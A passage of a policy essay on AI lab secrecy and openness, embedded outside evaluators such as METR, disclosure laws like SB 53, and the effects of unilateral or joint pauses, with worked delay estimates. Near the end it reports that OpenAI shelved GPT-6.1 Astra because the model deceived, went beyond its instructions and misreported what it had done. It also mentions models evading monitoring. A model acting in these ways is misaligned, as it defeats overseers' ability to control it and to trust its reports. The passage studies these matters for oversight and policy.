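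This disagreement depends on how much the extra information would speed up rivals, which nobody involved tried to estimate. A competitor would learn little about how to train a model from a safety case, and somewhat more from a test score. Giving 10,000 people access creates the largest risk, because a competitor needs only a few of them to collect the model's answers for it.

Readers also worried about misuse. To study how a model behaves without its safeguards, researchers need a version that refuses nothing, but labs have been reluctant to share one with academics. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether someone is testing such a model or abusing it. The reader who raised this came to think monitoring could work if each researcher got a limited allowance and people, assisted by AI, checked about one transcript in a thousand.

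Another reader doubted that publicity would spread power at all, because somebody has to decide what goals a superintelligence gets. If the developers inform the president, the decision passes to the president. If they try to involve the public, no existing procedure can turn the wishes of billions of people into goals for a machine. This is a serious objection to the hope that openness leads to democratic control. But Kokotajlo's proposals would be worthwhile even without democratic control, because they would give legislators, courts and employees a chance to learn of a small group's advantage and object before the group used it.

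A further objection is that a rule of openness may disadvantage careful labs most. Safety benefits most if information flows from reckless companies to careful ones. If careful labs are also better at keeping secrets, asking every lab to disclose more makes the labs one would want to win give up the most secrecy. A voluntary promise would be worse than a law in this respect, because reckless labs could decline to make it.

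### Kinds of openness

Kokotajlo admits that he used to think about openness too simply, as a scale from total secrecy to published weights and code. Bostrom had already separated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness of most kinds to do good in the short term and found the long term harder to judge.

Bostrom rated openness about safety techniques and goals highest for the long term. He thought both were plausibly good whether one cares mainly about people alive today or equally about all future generations. People alive today gain from getting useful AI within their lifetimes, which favors speed, while future generations gain far more from AI arriving safely than from it arriving a few years sooner. Bostrom was more doubtful about openness on source code, science and possibly capabilities, since it could tighten the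 race just when advanced AI arrives.

Publishing safety techniques is useful because nobody knows which lab will build AGI first, and a published technique is available to whichever lab does. Openness about goals lets outsiders object to them and may reassure rivals who fear the worst. But outsiders have to take the lab's word about those goals until they can check that the system has them.

Secrecy about capabilities is the hardest case to judge because "capabilities" can refer to two kinds of information. A lab can reveal *what* its model can do, as Kokotajlo wants, or *how* to build such a model. Revealing what a model can do warns the public and probably does little to speed up the race, while revealing how to build it helps rivals catch up.

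### Whether safety findings can be separated from capability findings

Bostrom's ranking is useful as a policy only if a lab can publish its safety findings without giving away capability findings. Pachocki has remarked that progress in alignment has been tied to progress in AI generally, which suggests that this is difficult. The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows why the two kinds of findings are hard to separate.

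In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and researchers train the first model to produce outputs the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. They were motivated by safety, since it is hard to write down a formula for what people want.

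RLHF also made language models much more useful. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original model, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that RLHF research had sped up AI only slightly, because the method was simple and others would soon have adopted something like it. He also argued that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models and so helped bring about ChatGPT and the investment that followed.

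Nobody can rerun those years without RLHF, so the size of its effect is a matter of judgment. Both sides accept that this safety technique made AI more useful, but they disagree about how soon someone else would have found it. A technique that makes a model do what people want is likely to make it both safer and more useful, because customers also want models that do what they ask.

Findings about whether a model is dangerous, such as a report that it deceived its testers or that a monitoring system missed an attack, generally give a competitor little help in building a better model. They may help attackers, but a lab can often fix the flaw before publishing.

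### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responded to this problem by making its research "nondisclosed-by-default", a policy Nate Soares announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Results would stay inside MIRI unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI feared that a better understanding of how minds work would help people build AI as well as control it. It also wanted its researchers to follow ideas without having to ask whether each was safe to share.

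Two years later, MIRI reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the new research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Some of MIRI's other theoretical work had stayed public throughout. By 2024 MIRI had turned mainly to policy and public communication because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

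The research might have failed just as badly in the open, since MIRI had picked an extremely hard problem. But the policy made the failure less useful. Outsiders couldn't suggest corrections during the work or learn afterwards which approaches to avoid. They also can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm, because that depends on whether the unpublished results would have helped anyone build AI. The loss was limited because MIRI was a small institute. It would be greater at a frontier lab, where a similar policy would cover experiments on models that no one else can study.

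### Evaluators inside the labs

If a lab can't publish evidence without helping its rivals, it can show the evidence to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. The value of this depends on what the outsiders are allowed to see and say. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version with fewer restrictions. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

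*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers still had to consider that a harsher review might never have appeared.

Anthropic improved the terms in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. The six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture,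 as Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, shows how much a company can still hide. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

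According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

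The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers who want to decide between these explanations or check the 80% can't see much of the evidence METR saw.

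The redactions show that the separation problem also affects evidence about risk. The public could use data on how much AI speeds up a lab's research to judge how close the lab is to losing control of that process, but competitors could use the same data to learn which uses of AI are productive. Anthropic's reason for the cuts is therefore plausible, but a company that wanted to avoid embarrassment would give the same reason, and only METR is in a position to determine which motive explains the cuts.

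Even so, outsiders with private access have found things that the public would not have learned. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report on the risk of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

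METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Without METR's access, the public would have known only that the company was below two.

### How independent the evaluators are

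In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei proposed embedding evaluators and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can make METR leave. METR has about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them.

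METR's funding is a further concern. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work but accepts access and tokens (free use of the models) from the companies. Gyges counts the tokens as support worth millions of dollars, and points to overlaps between METR's past funders and Anthropic's investors.

These ties don't show that METR has softened any finding, and its reports on Anthropic include several unfavorable ones. But a check has to work even when the relationship is bad, and Anthropic could end METR's access when the public most needed it. Withdrawing access would at least be visible, and other labs and regulators would ask why. Irene Solaiman, now policy chief at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can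 repeat. Tests are especially hard to repeat when details have been redacted.

Using several evaluators reduces dependence on any one of them. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A request for delay is less serious than a veto, but a warning about a model in internal use may be of little value if it arrives after the lab has moved on to the next model.

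### What the law requires labs to disclose

A company can opt out of an agreement with METR, but not out of a law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

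Other parts of SB 53 give the public less. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others, so a model that never leaves the lab needs no report. The developer must send summaries of its assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see them. It must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. It may omit trade secrets and anything that would endanger security from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters for secret projects because outsiders may have no other way to learn of those dangers.

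New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Legislators rewrote the act to follow California's law closely, so it should treat internal use in much the same way.

| Check | What the public gets | What the company can hold back | Internal use |
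|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | METR's conclusions and some of the evidence | Any non-public information | Covered |
| METR at Anthropic under the October terms | METR's own assessments | Narrow categories set in advance | Covered |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Each assessor's own findings | Confidential information, and it can request delays | Depends on the agreed scope |
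| SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on released models | Trade secrets and security details | In the framework, and in confidential summaries to the state |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |

SB 53 requires developers to report only certain incidents. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify.

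### How far these checks replace open research

Embedded evaluators are a reasonable substitute for openness for checking whether a lab's account of a known risk is accurate. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private figures without publishing anything that would help a competitor. Open research might have allowed a more reliable check, but it would also have given competitors the methods.

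They are a weaker substitute when nobody knows what to look for. For its study of four companies' internal agents earlier in 2026, METR had to write its questions in advance and connect each one to a specific worry about misalignment, so it had little chance of finding problems it hadn't thought of. Employee-like access should help, because an evaluator can follow up a chance remark or an odd result. But six people can follow up only a limited number of these, and they can't discuss what they find with most of the researchers who might recognize it.

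Evaluators also don't do the safety research that others would do with the same access. Kokotajlo wanted thousands of academics to criticize the latest models and also use them to work on alignment. Even a trustworthy conclusion gives those academics almost nothing to build on if the evidence has been removed.

The AI Futures Project has since proposed a more radical remedy called Plan A, in which the United States and China would let each other, and nearly everyone else, see all AI research except secured items such as model weights. Each side could then object to anything it considered dangerous. No one would have to decide what counts as a safety finding, since the research would be open. The plan would also destroy the commercial value of the labs' methods and much of America's lead, so it makes sense only as part of an agreement that limits the race. A lab that adopted it alone would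 give its methods to its rivals and get no restraint in return.

Evaluators and disclosure laws do the least to limit concentrated power. They can reveal that a company has an extremely capable system, and perhaps that someone has trained it to favor its owners. But the company still chooses the system's goals and who can use it, and neither METR nor the reporting rules in California and New York can override those choices.

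## How much one lab's decision changes the course of AI

A lab can decide what its own AI systems are for and who uses them, but it has much less control over what other labs build. How much its restraint slows AI as a whole depends on what it stops doing. If the leading lab withholds its findings, the labs behind it progress more slowly, but its own research continues, so the most capable AI arrives as early as it would have anyway. If the leading lab pauses its research, the most capable AI arrives later unless a rival builds it just as soon.

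### A worked example

Suppose the leading lab is two months ahead of its rivals and supplies 15% of the ideas their progress depends on (these figures are invented). If it pauses for 12 months, the rivals work without its ideas at 85% of their usual speed and make 10.2 months of progress, 1.8 less than usual. Because they also started two months behind, the frontier (the most capable AI that any lab has) ends up 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 months behind where it would have been.

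The table compares this with the leader's other options. It measures progress in months from the leader's starting point, so the rivals begin at −2.

| What the leader does | Leader after a year | Rivals after a year | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues, and its ideas spread | 12 | 10 | None |
| Continues, but withholds its ideas | 12 | 8.2 | None |
| Pauses alone | 0 | 8.2 | 3.8 months |
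| Pauses, and all rivals pause too | 0 | −2 | 12 months |

The rivals make the same progress over the year whether the leader withholds its ideas or pauses alone. If the leader withholds its ideas, it finishes the year almost four months ahead, with an AI that nobody outside the lab can match or check. If it pauses, no lab has an AI that capable yet, and the former leader is 8.2 months behind.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all the rivals stop for the same 12 months. The expected delay is 0.8 × 3.8 + 0.2 × 12, or about 5.4 months. The unlikely case in which everyone stops contributes 2.4 of those months.

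Doubling any one of the lead, the share of ideas, or the chance that others stop adds about a month and a half to the expected delay, so no single figure dominates. But people disagree more about some figures than others. Each row below changes one figure and holds the rest constant.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's head start | None | 4 months | 3.8 to 7.0 months |
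| Leader's share of rivals' ideas | 5% | 30% | 4.5 to 6.9 months |
| Chance that all rivals stop | 0% | 50% | 3.8 to 7.9 months |

The chance that rivals stop matters most on these ranges and is the hardest to estimate, because no leading lab has ever announced a full pause, so we haven't seen how the others would respond. Test scores give a rough idea of the head start. The three leading American labs were close together in late 2026, so an estimate of two months may be too high.

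The 15% is close to a guess. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling". If that is right, rivals with as much computing power would soon find most of the missing ideas themselves, and the loss would be smaller than 1.8 months. Leading labs already keep many of their methods secret, so a pause would deprive rivals only of the ideas that currently leak out. Rivals could speed up if the pausing lab's researchers left to join them or if the lab rented them its idle computers.

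A pause by the leading lab delays the frontier by one day for each day it lasts, but only for about the first ten weeks, until rivals catch up. After that, each month of pausing adds only four or five days. A three-month pause would therefore delay the frontier by almost two and a half months, nearly two-thirds of the delay from a full year. Extending the pause from one year to two raises the delay from 3.8 to 5.6 months if the leader stops alone, but from 12 to 24 months if everyone stops. A long pause is therefore worthwhile mainly if others join, though a short one can do some good without their cooperation.

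A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time well. If the new leader is less careful than the old one, a few extra months may not make up for that.

### Why a pause by one lab might change little

Anthropic, itself a leading lab, argues in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it considers necessary, and that a slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic still thinks that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could do it effectively, and it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

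Such a joint pause would be hard to arrange. Anthropic complained in remarks to CNN, "I don't have a brake pedal" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Several well-funded labs in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic points to the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that verification can work, but concedes that such systems took decades to build.

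Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to start training a system only if the company was sure beforehand that its safeguards would be good enough. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that when Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued. Nolan also notes that the June statement came a week after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of $965 billion, and that some observers suspected the company of stirring up hype.

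Kaplan's remark goes further than Anthropic's later statement, which says that a lone pause accomplishes "much less" than a joint one. In the worked example, a lone pause still delays the frontier by almost four months, though that may not be worth giving up the lead. Anthropic's argument deserves a more careful check because the company had a great deal of money to lose by stopping, but that isn't a reason to reject it.

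The case against pausing alone depends heavily on the pausing lab being more careful than its rivals and on that care making a difference. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If no lab knows how to make superintelligence safe, which one leads matters less, and a delay of a few months becomes more attractive.

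In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. The institute admits in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that the letter "was not heeded". This is only weak evidence of how labs would react if a leading competitor stopped, because labs lose nothing by ignoring an appeal from outsiders.

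Governments may also refuse to go along. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a fair objection to a long pause, but less so to a short one. Suppose the three leading American labs all stopped for a year, and their nearest competitors kept going from six months behind, roughly the gap that recent measurements suggest. If those competitors got 40% of their ideas from the three leaders, they would work at 60% of their usual speed and take ten months to catch up. The frontier would be delayed by 10.8 months, compared with 12 if the whole world had stopped. A two-year pause by the three leaders would delay it by only 15.6 months, and the labs that kept going would end up well ahead of them.

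### Whether technology follows incentives whoever acts

Some people think that no lab's decision matters much because economic incentives determine which technologies people build. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers "will only delay the inevitable". The three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They discuss whether AI will replace workers rather than whether it will be safe, but the same reasoning would apply to AGI in general.

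Barnett and colleagues' main evidence that one lab's decision changes little is that different people often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process the world still uses to make aluminum. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 just two years later.

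They also argue that attempts to suppress a technology fail if it gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government's restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had other sources of energy, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They expect AI to be much harder to restrain because it has no good substitute and benefits its users quickly.

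Drago answers in *Technocalvinism* that societies often fail to adopt inventions within their reach. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Drago also thinks the theory is impossible to disprove, because its supporters can say that any neglected technology wasn't decisive or will still be adopted later. Drago thinks people can choose which technologies to develop *first*, and so have a defense ready before the danger arrives. For example, governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels.

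The history of public-key cryptography supports both sides. Outsiders rediscovered what GCHQ had kept secret, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but it took them three to six years, and even three years is a long time in AI. Nuclear weapons are a poor example of technology escaping control. Barnett and colleagues cite them because many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread, but only nine countries have them some eighty years after the first test.

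More importantly, Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology. Even if delay doesn't change whether machines eventually do most jobs, it matters a great deal for safety, because the danger depends on whether researchers know how to control an AI system by the time someone builds it. Mechanize's essay presents a choice between hastening automation and waiting for others to start it, and ends by advertising for engineers. If the company can hasten automation by hiring engineers, it can presumably slow it, at least slightly, by not hiring them.

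Other critics object to the stream metaphor. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now but thinks it could become more so, and could then choose its path. *Water Above the Ocean* points out that lakes and glaciers keep a lot of the world's water from ever reaching the lowest point. Such comparisons can't show how well a barrier would hold AI back. The incentives to build it are clearly strong, and because many labs are able to, one lab is unlikely to be able to stop it for good.

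### A pause as a signal

Some supporters of a unilateral pause expect it to work mainly by influencing other people's decisions. They imagine Anthropic announcing that it will stop work on capabilities for three months, move everyone to safety research, let outsiders verify this, and ask other labs to join. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would face pressure to follow, since their leaders have said they would stop if others did. Politicians would find it harder to dismiss the danger as hype. Labs further behind couldn't catch up much in that time.

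Opponents answer that a lab can send this signal only once. If nobody follows, the lab will have lost customers, staff and influence, and its next warning will carry less weight. They would rather wait until more researchers are worried. Suppose the chance that all rivals join a 12-month pause is 5% today and would be 30% in a year. With the other figures from the worked example, pausing now gives an expected delay of 4.2 months, and pausing in a year gives 6.3. If the lab has lost its two-month lead by then, pausing in a year gives only 4.9 months. The case for waiting also depends on no disaster happening in the meantime.

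Both sides cite the restricted release of Mythos Preview. Withholding the model probably cost Anthropic revenue, and it drew attention from governments. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal office for information security, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls the model perhaps the most emblematic evidence that AI's power and risks have become undeniable, and reports that many policymakers are now more open to acting. Anthropic had until then mostly supported transparency laws, but Amodei now wanted mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, governments could block a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe airplane.

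It is hard to say how much of this reaction was due to Anthropic's restraint. The model's abilities were alarming in themselves, and large banks with their own security experts told the US Treasury that the model was important. A public release followed by a wave of attacks might have caught politicians' attention even faster. Amodei, who runs the company, has an interest in presenting its decision as a turning point. Still, governments had a specific danger to respond to and a company that had visibly given something up. A general pause over fears of losing control would be a greater sacrifice, but it would point to a vaguer danger, and officials might not know how to respond.

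The reaction also changed release policy more than it slowed AI down. Within weeks of Amodei's essay, the US government had used export controls to temporarily block two of Anthropic's models, but nobody had to stop training. The blocking power Amodei proposes applies to deployment, so a lab might still run a blocked model internally.

### Releases that changed what others did

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT is probably the clearest case of one lab's decision changing the field. It spurred on Chinese labs and led to an investment boom. Drago notes that most people at OpenAI did not expect the product to succeed. Drago also mentions that Google published its Transformer paper even though this did not maximize its profits. In Drago's account, a few such choices brought AGI decades closer.

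"Decades" is hard to justify, since somebody else would very likely have released a popular chatbot before long. But even if ChatGPT brought the investment boom forward by only one year, it moved AI's timetable about three times as far as the lone pause in the worked example.

OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked when DeepSeek published R1's weights, so the release revealed little about what was possible. But it let anyone run such a model, and it changed how some competitors, such as Baidu, released their own.

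A release can change the field more than restraint can because its effects last longer. Others can build on released work immediately and indefinitely, while withholding it has an effect only until somebody else finds or publishes a substitute. So a lab that doubts pausing would change much should not assume that publishing would change equally little.

### The unilateralist's curse

One actor's publication can undo many others' restraint, which creates a problem even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several labs have the same dangerous finding, and any one of them can publish it. Each wants to publish only if doing so would be good for the world, but each may misjudge this. The lab that most overestimates the benefit is the one that publishes,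 so the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgment rather than the average one.

In their model, publication has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does harm. Each lab's estimate is *V* plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of *N* labs wrongly thinks publication is good is

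1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

For *V* = −1, *F*(1) is about 0.84, so a single lab mistakenly publishes 16% of the time. The chance that at least one lab publishes rises to 50% with four labs and 82% with ten, even though no lab is selfish or biased toward publishing.

The replications of GPT-2 are a small and fairly harmless example, since Leahy's decision not to release his version achieved little once the group at Brown had published theirs. When knowledge is more dangerous, each additional lab that has it makes its release more likely, which is one reason to limit how many people learn of a dangerous finding.

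Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgment suggests. They can talk to the others first, defer to them, or allow for the fact that anyone who turns out to be alone in favor has probably overestimated the benefit. Suppose the labs know that the value of publishing such findings varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule for each of four labs is then to publish only if its own estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. For a finding with a true value of −1, this cuts the chance of publication from 50% to about 9%. Little benefit is lost, because a finding with a true value of +1 still gets published 94% of the time.

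The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when an action, such as a joint pause, needs everyone's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a pause would be good for the world (*V* = 1) and each of four labs judges this with the same random error, at least one of them will wrongly refuse half the time. In 1939 Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to end Szilard's plan to keep fission research secret. Under the principle of conformity, a lab that is unusually keen on a release should therefore hold back, and a lab that is unusually skeptical of a joint pause should go along with it.

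*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a problem for all agents, when rational ones can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can manage it, and the stricter publishing rule is an example of how. It's less clear that AI companies would follow such a rule, because they usually gain customers, investment or prestige from a release, an incentive the model leaves out. But labs read much of the same research and probably make similar mistakes, which weakens the curse because ten labs may amount to only a few independent judgments.

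*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the idea that unilateral action is usually harmful. Acting alone can be right, such as when an employee exposes a danger that everyone else at a lab has agreed to hide. Conformity makes more sense when an action is irreversible, such as publishing the weights of a model that may help people make weapons.

### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI showed restraint several times within two months. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "Critical" hacking ability. This label means a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed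 the model's development until safeguards were in place. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the announcement.

Three days later, Pachocki wrote in an essay that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This is closer to a promise to pause than a promise to keep findings secret. But OpenAI decides what is needed, and he explained in the same essay that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared "safety bars", standards that a developer must meet before going further. He wanted these to be widely mandatory and suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

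On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model on a test of whether it stayed within its authorized task and another of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

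OpenAI gave up a product that people expected to be much better at working without human help, but the loss was limited. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. OpenAI then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only weeks.

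Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept a model with known faults away from hundreds of millions of users and showed that OpenAI's tests could stop a launch. It did much less to slow the development of more capable AI, because OpenAI had already trained the model and could keep learning from it. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during internal development as well as after release, an acknowledgment that canceling a release addresses only part of the danger.

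Three months earlier, OpenAI had argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). By September it was slowing parts of its own work, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on its behalf for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was skeptical and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in some states. In the same statement, Lehane says the company now supports several bills it had not endorsed before.

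### Why labs can't simply agree to stop

Other labs would be much more likely to stop if they could all sign an agreement, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, whatever their purpose. A joint pause could look like one of these, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell new products.

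The legal risk of a pause depends on how the labs arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its lab stops work on it, other labs stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement. A formal contract between the labs would carry the most legal risk. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output.

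A lasting pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, but a court would treat these as evidence of an agreement. Safety might not be an acceptable defense. The Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm, so the law can discourage an agreement that a court might have allowed.

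This strengthens the case for a unilateral pause as a signal. A lab that pauses publicly and lets its rivals decide for themselves takes much less legal risk than one that negotiates with them first, though it can't be sure that anyone will follow.

Government involvement could make agreement easier. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. However, the administration was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On December 3 the White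 House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

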